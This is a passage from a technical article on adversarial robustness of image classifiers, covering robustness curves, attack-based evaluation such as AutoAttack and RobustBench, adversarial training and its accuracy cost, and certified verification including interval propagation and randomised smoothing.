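| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 8 | 80% | 40% |
| 12 | 0% | 40% |
| 20 | 0% | 20% |
| 24 | 0% | 0% |

B is more robust at bounds of 4/255 and 12/255, and A is more robust at 8/255. A paper that reports only the result at 8/255 would correctly describe A as twice as robust as B at that bound, but a reader who took this as a general statement about the two models would be wrong at 4/255 and 12/255.

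Bastani and colleagues proposed two statistics. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose minimum distance is at most α, which is essentially one minus the height of the curve. They compare the model's answer with its answer at x, not with the true label, so an input that was misclassified from the start can still count as robust. Adversarial severity is the average minimum distance among the inputs that fail. At a bound of 8, A has a frequency of 20% and a severity of 2, while B has a frequency of 60% and a severity of 6. A fails less often, but its one failure takes a much smaller change. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important and use severity to separate models with similar frequencies.

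### Why attacks give only upper estimates

An attack that finds a mistake at distance 9 may have missed another at distance 3. Every measured distance is therefore at least as large as the true distance to the nearest mistake, and the measured curve lies on or above the true curve. If the evaluator keeps the smallest distance found for each input, adding an attack or running an existing one for longer can lower the measured curve but never raise it. A lower bound on the true curve requires a proof.

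This error can favour one model over another. Bastani and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples generated with Szegedy and colleagues' algorithm. The retrained network looked more robust when they measured it with the same algorithm, but the improvement disappeared when they used a stronger attack of their own.

A network built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is exactly linear within a small region around each input. Their attack finds the nearest adversarial example inside that region by solving a linear program, which computers can do efficiently. The nearest adversarial example overall may lie outside the region, so these distances are upper estimates too. A second network, which they retrained on examples from this attack, looked more robust under both measurements.

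Carlini and colleagues recommend raising the bound until accuracy collapses, a check that catches some weak attacks. At an L∞ bound of 1, which permits every possible image, true robust accuracy is zero unless the model gives the same answer to all of them. The same holds for 32×32 colour images at an L2 bound of √3,072, or about 55.4. If measured accuracy levels off at 30% as the bound grows, the attack is failing on those 30% of inputs.

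One common cause is a step size that stays the same as the bound grows. Twenty steps of 2/255 can't move any pixel further than 40/255, so if a researcher raises the bound from 8/255 to 64/255 and changes nothing else, the curve will go flat at 40/255.

However, passing the check is weak evidence that an attack works well at small bounds. An attack that blends each photograph into another that the model assigns to a different class would reduce accuracy to zero at a bound of 1 but find almost no adversarial examples at 8/255.

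### AutoAttack

Researchers used to choose and tune their own attacks, which made it easy to test a defence too gently. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks at a fixed bound, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with a step size that adapts to the progress of the search.
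- APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), a minimum-distance attack that combines a linear approximation of the model with projections.
- Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

The second loss guards against a numerical problem. A model computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. If someone multiplies all the scores by 100, the answers stay the same, but the top probability can get so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. The ratio avoids this. In the version that Rony and colleagues use, it is

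(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. The ratio is negative exactly when the model is wrong.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which the example model classified correctly. An ordinary PGD attack at 8/255 left the model robust on 58% of the 50 images, while a light version of AutoAttack with only its first two parts left it robust on 52%. The first part fooled the model on 19 of the 46 images and the second on one of the remaining 27, leaving 26. Each part attacks only the images that survived the earlier parts, so testing a weak model takes much less computation than testing a strong one.

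### RobustBench and its current scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 it fixes the bound at 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2, though seven of the 99 entries in the L∞ table use 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. Its standard L∞ bound for ImageNet is 4/255.

Croce and colleagues generally accept only models that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only make the gradient hard to use, which stops gradient-based attacks without removing the model's mistakes.

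In early April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model in the L∞ table correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones. Its training included 300 million additional synthetic images. On attacked images, the model from Mądry and colleagues' paper scored 44.04%, and an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images scored 0%. Croce and colleagues list a top score of 84.97% under L2. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is much harder, and its best L∞ score in RobustBench was 42.66%.

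Ranking by AutoAttack alone would have put a different model first. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence, and it ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. This matters most for defences that add a component to an existing robust model. Three such entries use MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, and one uses a neural ODE, a network layer that solves a differential equation.

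| Added component | Dataset | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases AutoAttack showed a gain, and a better attack turned it into a loss. For MeanSparse, the better attack used a smooth substitute for the added operator when computing gradients. For the neural ODE, attacking the original model and trying the resulting images on the modified one was enough. The losses of half a point may mean little, since the modified models faced attacks that the originals did not. But no evidence remained for the gains, the largest of which had been almost five points.

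### Thirty defences at every bound

The leaderboard's bounds are single points on each curve. *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, estimates the curves for 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 test images for each model and norm.

The researchers assembled seven minimum-distance attacks. Two of them, FMN and PDPGD, cover L0, L1, L2 and L∞, and the others each cover one to three norms. The pool includes ALMA and a new minimum-distance version of APGD. The new attack estimates the distance to the boundary from the dual norm of the gradient, starts with a ball of that radius, and then shrinks or expands it as FMN does. The researchers also repeated the attacks from five random starting points where the method allowed it, and aimed them at each of the nine most probable wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, each a forward or backward pass through the model.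 For every image, they kept the smallest distance that any run found.

Running the whole pool on every new defence would be expensive, so they looked for cheaper combinations. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and keeps giving queries to whichever run brings the measured curve closest to that of the full pool per query spent. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They score the result by

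(a₀·α₀ − area under the curve from these attacks) / (a₀·α₀ − area under the curve from the full pool)

where a₀ is accuracy on unaltered images and α₀ is the bound at which the full pool brings accuracy to zero. Attacks that never succeed score 0, and attacks that match the full pool score 1. The researchers built the combinations on 17 of the defences and tried them on the other 13, where the average score differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

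At the standard bounds, the 12,000-query combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 of these defences under L2, on 10 under L1 and on 5 under L∞. For one ImageNet model at an L2 bound of 3.0, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images robust and the combination left 15.5%. Under L∞, AutoAttack's robustness estimates were 0.2 points lower on average, and it used at most 6,691 queries per image. AutoAttack is therefore still slightly stronger for the norm and bounds that most papers report, and it uses fewer queries, but one run of the new method gives the whole curve.

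A run with few queries can also be enough to reject a new defence. The 4,000-query curve of one CIFAR-10 model lay entirely below the 12,000-query curve of another. More queries can only lower the first curve, so the researchers conclude that the first model is less robust at every bound. This holds under their 12,000-query test, but the true order could differ because the second curve is also an upper estimate, which a stronger attack might lower.

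The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, as the researchers acknowledge, so it has no counterpart to Square. A defence that disrupts gradients would look more robust under this test than it is.

### How much the ranking changes

The researchers ranked the defences by their robustness to AutoAttack at ten bounds to see how the rankings depend on the bound. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places somewhere in the range. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all 10 moved by at least two.

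The number of places that models move in the ranking somewhat overstates the instability, because many of the defences have similar scores. At the standard L2 bound of 0.5, AutoAttack's scores for seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 models lie between 62% and 68%, so a change of a few points can move a model five places. Some reversals are still large. For example, at that bound, one model scores 70.3% under the 12,000-query test, and another, which its developers trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together, scores 58.9%. The second model overtakes the first at larger bounds.

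### One index for the whole curve

A curve doesn't give a ranking by itself, so *Adversarial Frontiers* reduces each one to a number, the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, the researchers take the largest minimum distance that any of the defences achieved. These distances describe an imaginary model that matches the best real one on every image. The index is

area under the defence's curve / area under the imaginary model's curve

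On CIFAR-10 under L∞, the index runs from 1.3% to 87.7%.

The area under a robustness curve equals the average minimum distance. An image with a minimum distance of 9 counts as robust at every bound up to 9, so it adds 9 divided by the number of images to the area. Model A's average is 8.2 and model B's is 12.4. If both lists of distances cover the same images in the same order, the best distances are 5, 9, 9, 20 and 24, which average 13.4. Dividing each model's average by 13.4 gives an index of 61% for A and 93% for B, although A is twice as accurate at 8/255.

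B leads because of two images with distances of 20 and 24. If nobody needs protection beyond 10/255, it makes sense to count every larger distance as 10. A then leads with an average of 8.0 to B's 7.6. With a limit of 12/255, B leads again, 8.4 to 8.2. Taking the area under the whole curve avoids choosing a bound, but it gives weight to every bound up to the largest distance in the data, including ones that no user may care about.

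The same thing happens with the real defences. On ImageNet under L∞, the model with the highest accuracy at 4/255 (54.1%) is only fourth on the index, with 75.0%. The model at the top of the index scores 83.9%, and its accuracy at 4/255 is only 0.1 percentage points below the highest. On CIFAR-10 under L2, a model trained against L1 perturbations is 14th at the standard bound but third on the index. The index ranking would be a poor guide for a user who expects only small perturbations, as would the ranking at a single bound for a user who expects large ones.

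The model that ranks first on the CIFAR-10 index under L∞ is only third at 8/255, where its robust accuracy is 66.7%, against 67.9% and 67.8% for the two models ahead of it. It seems to be a network that RobustBench lists with 88.74% accuracy on unaltered images, which is also well below the other two, so its advantage almost certainly lies at bounds above 8/255. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' report that they saw only one pair of L∞ curves cross beyond the standard bound, on ImageNet.

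Ranks on the index differ between norms even for closely related models. Two CIFAR-10 defences from the same paper share an architecture, but one was trained against L2 perturbations and the other against L∞. The L2 model is first under L2, second under L1, fifth under L0 and twelfth under L∞. The L∞ model is ninth under L∞ and nineteenth under L0.

The scores are relative to the other defences in the comparison. A new defence that does better on some images raises the area of the imaginary model and lowers the other defences' scores. Their ranking doesn't change, since every area is divided by the same number. More queries can raise a score, because they lower the imaginary model's curve too. One CIFAR-10 defence went from 60.8% to 64.6% under L0 when the researchers increased the queries from 4,000 to 12,000, though its measured distances could only have shrunk.

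The researchers recognise that an area can't show whether a defence does better against small or large perturbations, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose. Those who know which part matters could report the area up to a stated limit, which would keep most of the index's stability without rewarding robustness at bounds beyond that limit.

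## Training against a chosen bound and what it costs in accuracy

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which attacks the network while it learns and trains it on the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write this as choosing the weights θ that minimise ρ(θ), the average worst-case loss defined earlier:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ α of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, training repeats three steps:

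1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on each one against the current network, staying within α.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the labels of the originals.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

The bound enters only through the first step. For a linear classifier we can see exactly what it does there. Let the label y be +1 or −1, so that y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right. An L∞ attacker can lower this number by α‖w‖₁, so training minimises the average of

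loss( y·f(x) − α‖w‖₁ )

With weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, the worst-case score is 0.3 at α = 0.1 and −0.4 at α = 0.2. A larger α therefore penalises large weights more heavily. Under an L2 bound, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁.

For a deep network, step 3 treats the altered image as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final losses were tightly clustered. A single PGD run is therefore a reasonable substitute for the maximum, though there may be much worse images that gradients don't lead to.

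### The training bound and the test bound

A network can be tested at a different bound from the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an L∞ bound of 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Under their strongest attack at 0.3, its accuracy was 89.3%. Accuracy dropped sharply just above that bound, so a high score at 0.3 is not evidence of robustness at 0.4.

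In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks at four bounds, using four methods that perturb each training image in a single step. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, both in percent.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
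| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 48.2 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |

Each column appears to use the same bound for training and testing. The N-FGSM figure at 8/255 matches the paper's main results for that test bound, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks in those results exceeds 53% at 8/255, so the scores of 61% to 67% in the first column must come from an easier test. (For MultiGrad at 8/255, the original table gives 43.3%, which is its AutoAttack score. The 48.2% here is its PGD score from the main results.)

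The second number falls from left to right partly because the test gets harder. Testing one network at several bounds separates this from the effect of training. The N-FGSM network trained at 8/255 scores 69.1% at 3/255, 61.4% at 5/255, 27.9% at 13/255 and 14.2% at 17/255. At 4/255 it would score about 65%, which is no better than the network trained at 4/255, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 8 points lower. Training at twice the bound one needs therefore seems like a poor choice here. A larger training bound does help against large perturbations. The network trained at 16/255 scores 29.2% at that bound, well above the 14.2% that the network trained at 8/255 scores at 17/255, but its accuracy on unaltered images is another 18 points lower.

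Training can also use larger changes than the stated bound. N-FGSM first adds random noise of up to 2α to every pixel value, then takes a step of size α, and doesn't trim the result back to the stated bound. SORA adds noise of up to α and then takes a step of up to 2α, also without trimming. A network "trained at 8/255" by either method may therefore be trained on changes of up to 24/255.

### Catastrophic overfitting

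Training against a ten-step attack takes eleven forward and eleven backward passes through the network for every batch, while one-step training takes two of each. But one-step training can fail suddenly, often within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with the plain fast gradient sign method, the network classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly and 69.7% under the same one-step attack, but only 0.01% under ten-step PGD.

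Each training image altered by the sign method sits at a corner of the L∞ cube. The network can learn to classify that corner correctly while still misclassifying points between it and the original image. One network with this failure scored 38.2% under a one-step attack at 3/255 and 91.3% at 5/255. Robust accuracy can't rise with the bound, so the 5/255 attack must have missed images that fool the network. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network has adapted to particular perturbation sizes.

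Large bounds make the failure more likely. Mądry and colleagues observed that in a small ball the loss is often close enough to linear that one step and many steps find similar images. The loss can curve more across a larger ball. In the table, MultiGrad remains robust through 12/255, but its accuracy under attack drops to zero at 16/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images rises slightly at that bound, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would not notice the failure.

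A common remedy is to start the one-step attack from a random point, but it isn't reliable. With a random start, the same kind of network reached 47.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while a wider one reached 0.06%. The wider network scored 92.1% under the one-step attack, higher than its 84.1% on unaltered images.

SORA instead estimates how far a single step should go. Suppose the loss rises with slope s at the start of a step of size η and with slope s′ at the end. If the loss follows a parabola, its peak is at a distance of

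η / (1 − s′/s)

For example, if the slope halves over a step of 4/255, the peak is at 8/255. SORA replaces the numerator with a small constant, caps the result at 2α, and draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and that limit. It takes the slopes from gradients that training already computed for earlier batches, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always used the largest step allowed, so the estimate had little effect. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of colorectal tissue, where SORA scored 45.6% under PGD in one comparison and removing the estimate cut this to 17.2%. Ten-step training is slower than SORA but was more accurate on PathMNIST, averaging 54.5% to SORA's 43.6%.

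### Two kinds of error under attack

Even when adversarial training works, it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training gave 92.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under PGD at 8/255. Ten-step adversarial training lowered the first figure to 79.4% and raised the second to 50.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 73.9% to 53.6%.

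Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong, and boundary error is the share that it gets right until the attacker alters them. Without adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network has an ordinary error of 7.1% and a boundary error of 92.9%. Adversarial training cuts boundary error to 28.8% but raises ordinary error to 20.6%.

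Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ α of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's class probabilities change. The second term penalises only this change and doesn't depend on the true label. The weight β sets how much ordinary accuracy the developer will give up for stable predictions, so the trade-off has a second control besides α. With β = 6, TRADES gave 78.5% on unaltered images and 50.9% under PGD, close to the results of ten-step training. But the decomposition only separates the two kinds of error, and doesn't show that reducing one has to increase the other.

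### A problem where the cost is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem where robustness conflicts with accuracy. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at the label times a small value s.

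With p = 0.95, s = 0.05 and 10,000 weak features, the average of the weak features is 0.05 times the label, give or take about 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is almost never wrong. An attacker with an L∞ bound of 0.1 can shift every weak feature by 2s against the label, which flips the sign of the average and makes the classifier choose the wrong class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and the attack can't change its predictions, because turning that feature from +1 to −1 would take a change of 2.

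No classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. The attack makes the weak features of a positive input look exactly like those of a negative one. If the positive input's strong feature is +1, the attacked input is then indistinguishable from an unaltered negative input whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier must give both the same answer, so it is right on the attacked input only if it is wrong on the unaltered one. Inputs with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. The strong feature is correct for the other 95%, so the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

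*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the argument above applies to any classifier. The more important question is whether photographs resemble this problem at the bounds people use.

### The best any classifier could do

One approach is to derive a limit that holds for every possible classifier, as *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) does. The limit rests on the fact that if two inputs from different classes lie within 2α of each other, no classifier can be robustly correct on both.

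For a finite set of inputs and two classes, the fewest errors an otherwise unrestricted classifier can make equals the largest number of pairs that can be formed from inputs of opposite classes within 2α of each other, using each input at most once. Any classifier, restricted or not, must make at least one error on each pair.

The five-point example from earlier has 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. At α = 0.2, only one pair can be formed, for instance 0.4 with 0.7, so no classifier can exceed 80% robust accuracy. At α = 0.3, two pairs can be formed, and the limit is 60%. The toy classifier reaches both limits. At α = 0.4, the limit is still 60%, which a classifier that always outputs "class 0" would reach, but the toy classifier scores only 20%.

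Optimal transport extends the pairing from individual points to whole distributions. It asks how cheaply one can move the probability of one class onto the other, if a move of up to 2α is free and any longer move costs 1. For two equally common classes, with C as the lowest total cost:

lowest possible robust error = (1 − C) / 2

If every move is longer than 2α, C is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero. C falls to 0 if every move can be kept to 2α or less, and then no classifier does better than random guessing.

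### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images from different classes in real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the bounds α they considered, these distances were all greater than 2α, so some classifier is both accurate and robust on all of those images. They concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods and from poor generalisation to new images.

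The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because samples can be far apart even when their distributions overlap. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, two random inputs from different classes will almost certainly differ by several units in some feature. Since 2α is only 0.2, the classes in a sample would be well separated. A classifier that memorised the sample could be perfectly robust on it, but no classifier can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust on new inputs.

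For photographs, I think the argument from human vision is the better one. If α is small enough that people still recognise every image in the ball, then a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people already are. The loss of accuracy must then come from what networks can learn from limited data. The leading model on RobustBench supports this view, because it was trained with 300 million extra images and is only about a point less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network on the same leaderboard.

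### Model capacity and the shape of the boundary

Network size matters too. Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD with a bound of 0.3, and the networks gave the same answer for every digit, although ordinary training had made them accurate. Larger networks reached lower loss on attacked images. A decision boundary that stays outside a ball around every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

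Preetum Nakkiran made a related theoretical argument. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, he found a classification problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (ordinary error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. If γ were 0.5, an ordinary error of 1% would force a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran's conclusion was that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a richer class of models can avoid the loss.

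Morris and colleagues take this to its limit by allowing a classifier of any shape. They compare the classifier with the lowest robust error at α with the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at every point and so makes the fewest ordinary errors. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class. It is the farthest that any point in one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that

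- the distance is at most a constant times √α if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- the distance is at most a constant times α if the boundary is smooth.

The theorem applies to two-class problems and any norm, with a definition of smoothness that depends on the norm. It requires continuous probability densities, and the more probable class must become clearly more probable than the other as one moves away from the boundary. The theorem does not cover Tsipras and colleagues' problem, because the strong feature takes only two values.

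Moving the decision boundary slightly can reduce accuracy very little. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, class 0 has density 0.5 everywhere, and class 1 has density x. The Bayes classifier switches classes at 0.5 and has an error of 37.5%, because the classes overlap. The best robust classifier against perturbations of up to α switches at 0.5 − α. When α = 0.1, it switches at 0.4 and has an ordinary error of 38.0%. Its robust error is 47.5%, compared with 48.0% for the Bayes classifier. Moving the boundary by α adds only α²/2 to the ordinary error here, because the two classes are almost equally probable near 0.5.

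The result is a large improvement on an earlier one by Morris and Murray, in which the distance shrank in proportion to α^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image with α = 8/255, that expression is 0.999, while √α is 0.18, so the earlier result was almost uninformative. But the constants in the new theorem depend on the data and still tend to grow with d.

The theorem's finite-data version is impractical for images because it requires on the order of α^(−C·d) samples, where C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images, and the training set has 50,000. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a small bound need not reduce accuracy much in principle, but it can't be used to explain or predict the 14 points that a real network loses.

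### A different bound for each input

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from using the same bound α for every training image. Some images lie much closer to another class than others do, so a bound that suits most images can be too large for these.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed bound with each image's margin, its distance to the model's decision boundary. The method, Max-Margin Adversarial training, looks for the shortest perturbation that makes the model wrong and reduces the loss at that point. Because the point lies on the boundary, the boundary there has moved further from the image once the model classifies the point correctly. The method then measures the margin again, and the bound grows with it.

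Ding and colleagues also show that training with a fixed α maximises a lower bound on the margin when the margin is larger than α, and an upper bound when it is smaller. In the first case, the attack stays on the correct side of the boundary, and reducing the loss there helps keep the boundary away. In the second, the attack can land well past the boundary, and correcting the model at that distant point may leave the nearest part of the boundary where it was or even bring it closer. They report that their method works on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

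Maximising the average margin amounts to maximising the area under the robustness curve, so it doesn't necessarily give the best score at a single bound such as 8/255.

Two later methods adjust the bound by trial and error. In *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) store a bound for every training image. They raise it if the model still classifies the image correctly under an attack at a slightly larger bound, and lower it if the model fails at the current one. They report better accuracy on unaltered images with a small loss of robustness. In *CAT* (customised adversarial training), Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) also adapt the label, reducing the target confidence in the original class as the image's bound grows. They report better accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images.

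ATAS, from the table above, adapts the step size for each image instead of the bound. It keeps a running average v of the squared length of the image's gradient and uses the step

η = 2α · c / (c + √v)

where c is a small constant. An image with almost no gradient gets a step of nearly 2α, one with √v = c gets α, and steeper ones get less. At 8/255 this gave the best accuracy on unaltered images of the four methods, 87.3%, and the worst under PGD, 41.9%. At 12/255 its average under PGD was 12.1%, with large differences between runs. Smaller steps for the most sensitive images thus preserved ordinary accuracy at the expense of robustness. SORA uses one estimate for the whole network, on the reasoning that catastrophic overfitting affects all images at once.

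## Proving robustness within a bound

If every attack on an image fails, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the attacks missed it. A certificate rules out the second possibility. It is a proof that the model gives the same answer at every point in the ball, including all the points that no attack has tried, so a better attack can't overturn it. A model's certified accuracy at α is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a proof covers the whole ball. For any one model,

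certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If a model has a certified accuracy of 60% and scores 75% under attack, the remaining 15% of inputs are undecided.

A certificate proves that a model's answer is stable, not that it is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be confidently wrong about an input and have a certificate that it stays wrong throughout the ball. The paper also distinguishes being robust from being provably robust. An adversarially trained network may withstand every known attack even though there is no way to prove it robust, while a formula gives a linear classifier's exact distance to the boundary, even if that distance is tiny.

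### Checking a bound and computing a radius

A verifier takes a model, an input and a chosen α, and tries to prove that the model is robust at that α. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle (a language for stating properties of neural networks), sets an L∞ bound of 0.005 for an MNIST network and uses a verifier called Marabou to prove that the network is robust at the first two images. That bound is 1.3 grey levels, a sixtieth of the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for attacks on MNIST. The tutorial warns that fewer images will pass as the bound grows.

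Other methods compute a certified radius, the largest α for which they can prove that a given input is robust. The radii for a whole test set give the certified accuracy at every bound, just as minimum distances give the robustness curve. A verifier can also find a radius by bisection, starting at 8/255, then trying 12/255 if the proof succeeds or 4/255 if it fails, and so on. The certified radius is never larger than the true minimum distance, and the distance that an attack finds is never smaller, so the true value lies between them.

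### Interval propagation

The simplest verifiers compute the range of values that each neuron can take as the input varies within the ball, one layer at a time. For a linear neuron with weights w and an L∞ bound, the range is

w·x + b ± α‖w‖₁

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then turns a range from l to u into one from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). The next layer takes these ranges as its input.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

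h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1

A positive score means class A. At x = (0.5, 0.3), h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.2.

| α | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Computed range of the score | True range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

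At a bound of 0.02, the computed score is always positive, which proves robustness. At 0.05 the proof fails, although every true score is still positive. Interval propagation treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, so its lowest computed score combines h₁ = 0.55 with h₂ = 0.30. No input produces both values, because h₁ = 0.55 requires x₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.30 requires x₁ = 0.55.

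The error grows with α because each range widens in proportion to the bound, and the next layer adds the widths together even where the real changes would cancel. In this network, the computed score varies by 7α in each direction, while the true score varies by only α. The proof therefore fails once α reaches 0.2/7, or about 0.029, although the nearest input with a different answer is 0.20 away. In a deep network, each additional layer can multiply the error.

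### Complete verifiers

Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on the input. When both hidden neurons are positive, the score simplifies to x₂ − 0.1, so a method that uses this formula finds the true range at α = 0.05. At α = 0.15, x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.1 to 0.5, so the second ReLU may or may not output zero, and no single linear formula covers both cases.

A complete verifier splits the problem in two:

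- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.05.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.15.

Both are positive, so the network is robust at 0.15. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a real counterexample. But each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so thirty of them could require a billion. A larger α makes more ReLUs uncertain, which slows the proof. Brau and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with showing that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

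Incomplete verifiers are faster, but their failures need interpreting. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes testing the suggested counterexample on the real network and, if the network behaves differently, refining the approximation and trying again. The impossible pair of 0.55 and 0.30 would fail that test.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They take any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, many times over, and returns the class that f chooses most often. If the most common class has probability at least p_A under this noise and every other class at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 length below

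R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. In practice people set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A of at least 0.9, the certified radius is at least 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

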